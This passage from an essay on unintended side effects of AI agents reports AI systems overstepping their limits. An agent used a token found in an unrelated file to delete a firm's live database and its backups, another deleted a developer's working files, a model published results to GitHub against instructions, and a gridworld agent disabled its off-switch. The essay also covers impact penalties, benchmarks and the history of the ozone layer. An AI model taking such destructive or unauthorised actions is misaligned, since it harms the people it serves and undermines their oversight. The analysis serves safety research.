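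Railway's system checked only that the request carried a valid access token. The agent had found the token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage domain names and did not know it could also delete storage volumes. The safety rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. As quoted, the rule did not mention volumes.

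The deletion also removed the volume's backups, so PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway has since recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and to the backups. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum.

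When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the test environment would be affected. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of the cause, but if this one is right, Weld and Etzioni's planner could have made the same mistake. If its description of the delete command listed only a test volume as affected, the violation test would have found no conflict with a constraint protecting live data.

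A similar but less well-documented case dates from September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of some files without touching the originals. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. Ten earlier tasks in the same series had gone without trouble. The account rests on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer available.

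All of these losses were of a foreseeable kind. Anyone listing what an agent must not delete would have started with the live database. The incidents are therefore evidence that agents can destroy things people have already thought of protecting. Such losses should be easier to prevent than ones nobody anticipated.

### Scoring safe and unsafe success separately

Weld and Etzioni's softbot would receive a perfect score on a benchmark that measured only disk use. Several benchmarks from 2026 add a second test to distinguish tasks completed safely from those completed with a violation or a harmful side effect.

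*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 165 simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each model ran every task three times with each of three agent designs, for 2,970 episodes in total. A success counted as unsafe if the agent had skipped an identity check, made an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, or used invented data. With no check on its actions, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of the airline tasks, none of them safely. GLM-4-9B completed 28.7%, of which 0.7 percentage points were safe.

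Two of the designs added a verifier, another call to the same model that could reject an action before it ran. For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, verifiers caught up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet safe success stayed below 1%. The agents seldom found an acceptable way to finish after a rejection. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, the verifier could refuse an action, but the agent could rarely evade the problem by first making the action harmless. Verification also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it.

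*OSGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate a desktop computer. It adds risks to tasks that the agent can otherwise complete. Without a guardrail, the agent completed the task safely in 62.2% of runs and unsafely in 37.8%. The guardrail cut unsafe completions to 33.3% but left safe completions unchanged, and the agent did not complete the task in the other 4.4% of runs. The agent did worst on tasks where it could destructively overwrite or delete something.

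Stronger models complete more tasks, but not necessarily safely. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 ordinary tasks for coding agents. One model made small, harmless-looking changes to a task's instructions and wrote a test for a particular harm, and a second model attempted the task. If the second model passed the original test but caused the harm, the altered task became a candidate. Chen and colleagues kept the 150 candidates that model judges rated highest, then used them to test four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark.

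In one task, the agent has to append one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that people can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the second file after copying it, although nobody asked it to change that file. The results for all 150 tasks were as follows:

| Agent | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without the harm |
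|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these figures do not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. Human reviewers also judged only 84% of 25 sampled tasks to be valid. *ShellBench* (2026), which uses everyday tasks, gives a lower rate. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (about 11%) failed a safety criterion. *AgentS4D* (2026), by contrast, uses cases with deliberately introduced risks. Agents completed the task in 97% of their unsafe runs, so a completion test would have missed nearly all of those runs.

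In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents acted almost as often on shared systems, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone, as on contained ones (64.0% of runs against 65.5%). The study covered 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, which differed only in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in whether the operation was on a contained or a shared system.

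Ambiguity about the target mattered much more. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that were safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The tests used smaller or cheaper models and turned off requests for confirmation, so they are poor evidence about the best agents under supervision.

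All of these benchmarks require someone to specify the harm. Each harm test in *VeriHarm-Bench* checks the final state of the files for one designated harm, so it resembles a restore constraint more than a dont-disturb constraint. An agent that made a private file public for a minute and then reversed the change would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate of harm may be higher than measured. *SABER* (2026) covers more cases because it also counts harm from a series of actions that each look benign. But requiring an agent to complete the task without the specified harm still only adds a second success criterion.

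Published tests don't even cover all the rules that developers have written down. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has four clauses on controlling side effects and two on asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI has also published test prompts for the Model Spec. The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026) counted 47 prompts for the general clause on whose instructions take priority, but none for the clauses on side effects or irreversible actions. OpenAI says it tests agents' behaviour internally, so the count covers only the tests that outsiders can inspect.

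### Losses that nobody listed and nobody can undo

An operator can broaden a list of protected things. Weld and Etzioni allow a constraint that forbids the agent to change whether a given property holds of anything. Imposing this for every property in the agent's model would leave the agent able to do almost nothing, since even opening a file may change its recorded time of last access. A softer version penalizes changes instead of forbidding them, as *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) does for facts that differ at the end of a plan. Neither version covers a harm that no property in the model describes.

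Confirmation steps bring in a person who may know things that the model leaves out. But the person usually judges a description of the action, not its consequences. If Crane had received a request to delete a faulty test volume, approving it might have seemed reasonable. The warning "this volume contains the live database" would have been much more useful, but software can display it only if somebody has recorded the connection. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions need approval. If every action needs it, people may stop reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, though many of those were presumably harmless.

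A backup of a database allows recovery from a bad command, a misdirected pointer or a cause that nobody has imagined, as long as the cause does not also destroy the backup. Backups are therefore the best of the three safeguards against unforeseen data loss, but somebody must notice the loss while the backup still exists. For example, an agent might complete its task but also delete a table that a firm uses only for its annual tax return. Nobody would look for the table, and a 48-hour period for undoing the deletion would expire months before anyone needed it.

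A backup also restores only the data it contains, so recovering PocketOS's database did not make up for the time the rental firms lost on Saturday morning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which it had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a private messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions and published them on GitHub. Taking down the post would not have removed any copies that readers had already made.

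For losses that are both unforeseen and irreversible, limiting what the agent can reach does more than any of these measures. An agent with no connection to the live system can't damage it, whatever command it runs. Replit's separation of databases works on this principle. As with making the microbe depend on a synthetic nutrient, there is still a universal negative to check, but it is a smaller one: that no password, pointer or shared service within the agent's reach leads to the live system. At PocketOS, a single token within the agent's reach did.

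The separation ends when the work goes into use. Developers who build a new version of an app away from customers' data still intend to release it to those customers, and whoever approves the release has to judge how it will affect them.

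## Penalising large side effects instead of listing bad ones

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an artificial general intelligence a Task AGI if it carries out bounded jobs for its users and has no long-term projects of its own. His usual example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. It should not paint everything that could conceivably be a car, run over people in the way, or release self-replicating paint machines that keep going after the last car is painted.

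Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016) divides the problem into three parts. First, the AI has to use examples, instructions and answers to its questions to identify outcomes in which the task is done. Second, it has to find a plan that reaches such an outcome without bad side effects. Third, the users have to be able to verify, by further questioning, that the plan is acceptable, which is harder than checking that the cars are pink.

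Users could give the AI a list of bad effects, as Weld and Etzioni did with their dont-disturb constraints. Such a blacklist permits whatever it does not mention. If it forbids only hitting people and using poisonous paint, and a later version of the AI learns to engineer bacteria that excrete pink pigment, the list does not stop the AI from releasing them. A whitelist permits only what it mentions, so it blocks new abilities by default. But it would also block most useful work, since even painting a car with a brush wears out the brush and surprises the car's owner.

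Yudkowsky's alternative is an AI that avoids all large side effects, whether or not anybody has listed them. This requires an impact measure, which compares the world with a baseline, such as how the world would have been if the AI had done nothing. The designer subtracts the measured impact from the reward for doing the task.

### Four measures

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

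U = u − μR.

Here u rewards the task and has an upper limit, R is the impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. Let X be the event that the AI's start signal gets through, and ¬X the event that something blocks it. The two worlds will always differ in the position of some atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe a world w only by a list V(w) of the values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

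R = the maximum over all w of |P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given ¬X)|.

Taken literally, this formula can miss a disaster. Suppose 1,000 of the quantities behave like coin tosses and one more records whether a particular city exists. The city is certain to survive without the AI and to be destroyed with it. Each complete list of values then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in one case and zero in the other, so R is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Adding up the differences over all lists would correct this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work. They also propose other measures, such as how hard it would be to tell fifty years later whether the AI had ever been on.

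Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of states, the relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y.

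This is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. A broken vase makes every state with a whole vase unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses arbitrary goals where relative reachability uses states. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

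R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The number λ plays the role of μ. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will usually keep its ability to pursue the one people wanted, even if nobody specified it. They count gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that prevented its own shutdown would gain the ability to pursue almost anything.

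Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, work with planners that describe the world as a set of facts, called fluents. Let I be the facts true at the start, G the facts the goal requires and E the facts true at the end. A fluent side effect is a fact f that the plan made true without being asked, or one that it made false:

f ∈ E, f ∉ I and f ∉ G; or f ∈ I and f ∉ E.

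The planner looks for the plan with the fewest side effects. Klassen and colleagues also count effects on others. In one example, a truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. Driving straight to the factory blocks three goals that the animals might have, while a plan that cleans up some of the oil blocks only one. The count depends on a list of whose goals to consider.

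### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot can stand at a charger, a window or a door, and move between any two of them in one step. Moving directly between the charger and the door breaks a vase beyond repair. The robot starts at the charger, earns 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point for each move. The direct route earns 9 points but breaks the vase, while the route past the window earns 8.

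There are six states, three positions with the vase whole and three with it broken. The robot can reach all six while the vase is whole, but only three once it is broken. Ignoring the time taken to reach a state, relative reachability is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, for the short way and 0 for the long way.

To apply attainable utility preservation, we can use two auxiliary goals that each give 1 point per step, one while the vase is whole and one while the robot is at the charger. With a discount of 0.9 per step, 1 point at every future step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Doing nothing at the start is worth 10 on each goal. The short way lowers the value of the vase goal from 10 to 0 and that of the charger goal from 10 to 9, since the robot needs a step to get back. The penalty is (10 + 1)/20 = 0.55. On the long way, the first move has a penalty of 1/20 = 0.05 and the second has none, because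 the robot is one step from the charger both before and after it.

| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Points without a penalty | 9 | 8 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Points after subtracting 4 × relative reachability | 7 | 8 |
| Attainable utility penalty | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Points after subtracting 4 × attainable utility penalty | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Either penalty makes the robot go round the vase. But if the designer keeps the charger goal and replaces the vase goal with one that rewards being at the window, the penalty is smaller for the short way, which breaks the vase (1/19), than for the long way round it (3/19). Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing random reward functions over every state, which almost always give different values to a whole and a broken vase. In one of their small test worlds, five random functions were enough. But if the state description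 leaves out the vase, no function of those states can depend on it.

The example also shows a weakness in relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues introduced it because a simpler measure gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, breaking a second makes half of the rest unreachable, and so on. The total penalty for breaking all hundred is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for the first. The eleventh vase adds less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but then somebody has to choose the weights or an AI has to learn them from people.

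### SafeLife and later tests

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a larger test world on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they often lie in the way, and disturbing one can set off a chain of changes. To score side effects, the testers keep the grid running after the agent stops and compare its green cells with those in a copy where the agent never acted.

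Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. When agents had to build patterns in static levels, the strongest penalty cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.13 but also cut task performance from 0.48 to 0.27. Other levels contained "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells. When agents had to remove patterns in these levels, a mild penalty raised the disturbance of yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because destroying new cells brought the grid closer to its starting state. When agents only had to find the exit, an even milder penalty reduced the share of levels they completed from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage.

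Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the reward. The results, compared with an agent that had no penalty, were as follows:

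| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. Still, between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained, and the main comparison tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They advise that "developers should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

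More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. The method tightens the penalty after each observed violation and relaxes it otherwise, which kept the long-run average rate of violations close to a chosen target. Controlling that average does not protect against a harm that must not happen even once.

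Without such penalties, side effects remain common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The benchmark works like a whitelist, counting changes the user did not authorise.

### How impact penalties fail

Moving a thumb changes the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy by a tiny amount. If a penalty counts the things an action affects, every action gets the same penalty, because every action eventually affects everything within its reach. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their ranking unchanged, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty. An AI with a crude model of physics might be careful in every test, then stop being careful once it learned better physics. Measures that account for the size of each effect avoid the simplest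 version of this problem.

Chaotic systems make it hard to penalise side effects by their size, because small disturbances in them grow. Anything an AI does will eventually rearrange the atmosphere. If the penalty is the distance that air molecules move, it will be large whatever the AI does, and steering a hurricane into a city might add little to it.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by counting only changes in probability. In their example, an AI makes a capricious voter a breakfast of apricots instead of biscuits, which changes who wins an election. Nobody could have predicted how, so the breakfast's impact counts as low. A deliberately steered hurricane would still count, because the AI can predict where it will go. The penalty now depends on what the AI knows, which is a drawback. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be all right to release a poison as long as the AI did not know who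 would be hurt. A penalty based on predicted total deaths would cover that case, but not the release of a substance that the AI has no reason to think is poisonous.

An AI can also reduce its penalty by cancelling its own good effects. If it cures cancer and the death rate falls, it could kill enough people to bring the rate back up. Krakovna and colleagues produced a harmless version of this, called offsetting, in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Under several penalties that compared the world with one where the agent had never acted, it collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing one's effects is often right, as under Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint, but it is wrong here because people want the vase saved, which the penalty doesn't take into account.

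The opposite error is to stop the world from changing by itself, as the SafeLife agent did when it destroyed the yellow cells. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. In a milder case, an AI might build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather.

Which of these errors appears depends partly on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

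| Baseline | The penalty compares the world with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that others cause, such as taking sushi off a belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing in its latest step | Ignoring harm that doing nothing would also cause |

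With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three of their main tests. In Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, attainable utility preservation with this baseline passed every test. Relative reachability, which they ran with the plain inaction baseline, failed two. One tested whether the agent would leave its off-switch alone, and the agent disabled it, since staying on does not reduce what an agent can reach.

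The stepwise baseline still treats doing nothing as safe. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent at the wheel would not be penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that the agent might let go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice. Stuart Armstrong noticed a related problem with two AIs that serve as each other's backup. Each can reason that the other would have done the job anyway, and conclude that its own impact is almost zero.

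Comparing single steps also misses delayed effects, because an agent that puts a vase on the belt has not yet broken it. Both groups therefore simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, which is easy in a gridworld with a perfect simulator. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that errors would build up too fast for this to work in the real world, where agents observe only part of what is happening. They also object that an agent has to explore before it can calculate these penalties. The SafeLife agent took 1.1 million steps before its penalty began. Exploring without a penalty does no harm in a simulation, but an agent acting in the real world would need the penalty from its first step, and values learned in a simulation may not carry over.

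Sometimes the desired consequences are large. Curing cancer would raise the population and cut hospitals' income. A designer could exempt everything that follows from completing the task from the penalty, but that would also exempt the self-replicating paint.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose narrower exemptions. For example, the penalty can ignore the message an AI sends, although the message may then be dangerous. If an asteroid is approaching, two AIs can each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI considers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would then miss without the other coordinate, so giving the right answer counts as low impact. The scheme fails if the AIs can see that both are on.

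Finally, the designer has to choose μ or λ. In the vase example, attainable utility preservation makes the robot take the long way for any λ between 2 and 160. Below 2 it breaks the vase, and above 160 it stays at the charger. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a powerful AI may have no such safe range, because any noticeable action it takes might have large effects. A designer who lowers μ in small steps could see the AI do nothing a million times and then do something catastrophic.

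### Is low impact a simple concept?

Yudkowsky hopes that "big" is easier to specify than "bad". "Bad" depends on the full complexity of human values, whereas "big" might have a simple core that researchers could write down or an AI could learn from a manageable number of examples. He accepts that nobody has found this core. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) also reported that researchers still had trouble even defining low impact.

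The gridworld results give the hope some support, because one short formula prevents several kinds of damage that nobody listed, once a designer has fixed the states and the baseline. But choosing the states is a large part of the problem, as Fodor's fridgeons showed. The designer also has to make value judgements about which large effects to exempt. Yudkowsky therefore suggests using the measure more modestly, to pick out the largest effects of a plan so that people can decide about each. The measure would then not have to distinguish good effects from bad, but it would still have to include every effect that matters.

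The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that bounded tasks are the easier target. In Kosoy's view, a given agent's utility function is a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description, while the concept of "undesirable side effects" is very complex. It might therefore be easier to build an AI that works out what people want and pursues that. Yudkowsky replied that people have no known utility function. An AI would have to infer their preferences about situations far outside their experience, from human judges whom it could deceive.

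Kosoy is right about "undesirable", but an impact measure is meant to avoid judging what is undesirable by penalising large effects of all kinds. Including millions of irrelevant quantities would only make it less useful, so it needs less information about values than a full account of what people want. It still needs some to determine what to include and what to exempt. As Schimpf and Fluri argue, even an AI that understood human values perfectly could cause a catastrophe because it did not know what its actions would lead to.

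Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a third approach in a discussion of Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*. An AI could learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoid them. Suppose it cannot learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner should then predict at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. The AI would therefore get the benefit of an impact measure without anyone having to define one. Christiano added that learning has a better track record than definitions written by hand.

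Yudkowsky objected, first, that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each make four detailed and forty quick checks a day can look at 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophic act that the AI ranked 1,000th. Second, he feared that a learned concept would fail in some unusual case when the AI gained new options. Christiano's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns average accuracy. A learner that judged 9,999 changes perfectly and dismissed one catastrophic change as almost certainly harmless could still score far better than the 1% rule.

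Experience since then partly favours Christiano. Language models have learned a great deal about what people care about without anyone having to define it. Yet the frontier models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* made unauthorised changes in about one run in seven. That figure does not show whether the models misjudged the changes or never considered them. Better training on human judgement would help with misjudged changes, but a model has to notice a change before it can predict what people would say about it. An impact penalty has the same limit, since an agent can calculate it only from effects that its model predicts.

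## Refrigerant gases and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used for decades in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They met every requirement their developers had written down, but they damaged the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody in 1930 had thought of this effect, so neither a list of things to protect nor a penalty on predicted changes would have prevented it.

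### Four requirements for a new gas

Early refrigerators used toxic, corrosive gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. The engineer Charles Kettering, whose company made refrigerators, recalled the search for a replacement in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*. His colleagues first specified that the ideal gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive. The chemist Thomas Midgley settled on dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), later known as Freon.

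Kettering's *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* describes tests in which animals came to no harm even when Freon replaced all the nitrogen in the air they breathed. In 1930 Midgley showed the American Chemical Society that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable by filling his lungs with it and breathing out over a lit candle, which went out.

Midgley had nearly missed the discovery. He had only enough raw material for three or four small batches, and all but the first contained an impurity that quickly killed the test animals. If he had tested a contaminated batch first, he might have abandoned Freon for a reason unrelated to ozone.

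Kettering also praised Freon for being highly stable. But a stable gas that leaks out of a refrigerator stays in the air, and the specifications did not cover where it would go. More animal tests would have tightened the rule-of-three bound on poisoning, but they would not have shown where the gas went.

In 1930, scientists had little basis for predicting the damage. They knew about the ozone layer, and Sydney Chapman published a theory of how it forms that year, but nobody had worked out how chlorine destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in ordinary air. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* argues only that CFCs were new, persistent and certain to spread everywhere, and that each of these facts was a warning sign. Anyone could have deduced that any problem CFCs caused would last for many years. This argument benefits from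 hindsight, but it does not require any knowledge of ozone chemistry.

### "No conceivable hazard"

The British scientist James Lovelock later built a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in the open air. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *The Discovery of Global Warming* that Lovelock wanted to know whether summer haze over rural England came from industry. CFCs were useful markers because they were stable and came only from industry. On a voyage from England to Antarctica, Lovelock found the CFC CCl₃F in every air sample.

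Lovelock published the results in *Nature* in 1973, commenting that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". Weart's history adds that he did not want to stir up environmentalists. Prospect's *James Lovelock* connects the remark to his habit of asking how big a risk is. The concentration was tiny, about 70 parts per trillion in the northern hemisphere. Midgley's animals had breathed a closely related gas at roughly ten billion times that concentration.

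Lovelock nevertheless found that the amount of CCl₃F in the air was close to the total that industry had ever made, so very little of it was disappearing. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalls wondering whether CFCs were building up because nothing removes such inert compounds. His paper did not establish what would eventually happen to them.

### Where the gas goes

The chemist F. Sherwood Rowland took up that question in 1973 with Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that neither had much experience with the atmosphere. They began with the three usual ways gases leave the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured molecules, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidation attacks those with carbon–hydrogen bonds. None of these processes removes CFCs.

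A CFC molecule therefore drifts around until it reaches a height of about 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There, short-wavelength ultraviolet light splits it and releases a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule, and releases the chlorine atom to react again. One chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules this way, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in 1974.

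The cycle explains why a low concentration of CFCs was not reassuring. Ozone makes up about 3 parts in 10 million of the atmosphere. If every CCl₃F molecule that Lovelock measured eventually released just one of its three chlorine atoms, those atoms could remove about 23 times as much ozone as the atmosphere contains. The actual loss is far smaller because CFCs take decades to break down and sunlight keeps making new ozone.

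Earlier in 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the same cycle while studying chlorine from volcanoes and the planned space shuttle. Lovelock had the evidence that CFCs persist, but someone still had to connect it to the chlorine cycle.

Balloon samples in 1975 found CCl₃F at the heights and concentrations that Rowland and Molina had calculated. An undiscovered process could still have been removing CFCs near the ground. Researchers tested for this without having to identify the process, by comparing the total amount released with the amount still in the air. The difference is the amount removed by all processes, including unknown ones.

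If industry releases one unit of gas a year for 20 years and the average molecule lasts 50 years, about 16.5 units will still be in the air. If a hidden process shortens that lifetime to ten years, only about 8.6 will remain. By 1995 the measured lifetimes were 50 years for CCl₃F and 102 years for CCl₂F₂, within the ranges calculated 20 years earlier. Rowland concluded that no important removal process was missing.

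This argument covers unlisted processes because any gas that has left the atmosphere must appear as a difference between two totals. Nobody has a comparable total for harm, so there is no way to subtract the known kinds from one and see whether any others remain.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone over their station at Halley Bay. The October average, in Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead), had fallen from 300–320 in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls this the greatest surprise in the whole story.

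Models had not predicted the hole. In them, the chlorine cycle was most effective at heights of 35 to 40 kilometres, but most of the Antarctic loss was much lower down, where free oxygen atoms are too scarce for the cycle's second step. Clouds form there in winter, at about −80°C. Reactions on the cloud particles convert relatively inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight breaks up in spring. The resulting ClO molecules join in pairs, and sunlight splits the pairs and frees the chlorine without the need for oxygen atoms.

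Researchers who already knew that CFCs destroy ozone still missed the most destructive way it happens, even though some of the evidence was available. A satellite had observed polar clouds by 1982, and Rowland and a colleague presented early work on the surface reactions in 1984. But the models did not account for the possibility that chlorine would behave differently on cloud particles over the pole.

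The European Environment Agency describes the discovery as essentially serendipitous. The British had set up the station for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. Statistical reviews up to 1985 had found no significant ozone loss in the northern hemisphere. Rowland and Neil Harris then analysed each calendar month separately in a Swiss record that began in 1931, and found that ozone had fallen in several autumn and winter months.

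Flights in 1987 provided strong evidence of the cause. On 23 August an aircraft found high levels of ClO over Antarctica but almost normal ozone. By 16 September about two thirds of the ozone had gone, and it was lowest where ClO was highest. That month, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. Later agreements brought forward a complete phase-out to 1996 for the major industrial countries. But the concentration of CCl₃F, a CFC, had already risen from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 250 in 1987.

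### Unawareness and probability zero

Lovelock's phrase "no conceivable hazard" was partly a claim about what people could conceive. Economists use "unawareness" to mean never having thought of a possibility. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011) distinguishes this from thinking of the possibility and assigning it zero probability.

We can tell from people's choices whether they give an event probability zero or are unaware of it. An event is null for a person if changing what they would receive in that event never affects their preferences. A person who gives an event probability zero treats it as null, but cares very much about what they would receive if it didn't happen, because they regard that as certain. A person who is unaware of the event treats both the event and its negation as null.

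Suppose an investor is buying a refrigerator company in 1935. One clause in the contract pays the investor $1,000 if CFCs damage the ozone layer, and another pays $1,000 if they do not. An investor who is certain that CFCs are safe would pay nothing for the first clause and up to $1,000 for the second. An investor who has never thought about ozone, and does not read the clauses closely, would pay nothing extra for either. Asking this investor to price the clauses would make them aware of the possibility.

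Equivalently, a person is unaware of an event if they do not know it and do not know that they do not know it. In Schipper's model, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event, because they would need to have the event in mind to know this. They can still know that there are things they have not thought of.

Analysts sometimes replace each probability with a range, such as 45% to 55%. Svetlova and van Elst explain in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014) that this expresses more doubt about the listed possibilities but does not change the list.

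### "Something else" as a hypothesis

P(U), the probability that the microbe causes a catastrophe by an unlisted route, is the probability of a catch-all hypothesis. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) shows how a person can hold consistent beliefs about the arrival of something new without being able to name it. The paper also cites an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people who have been surprised before should expect more surprises.

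Midgley's employers could have given the catch-all a probability of 5%. That might have been a reason to introduce Freon slowly, or to prefer a gas that breaks down sooner, but they would not have known from that figure to send up a balloon.

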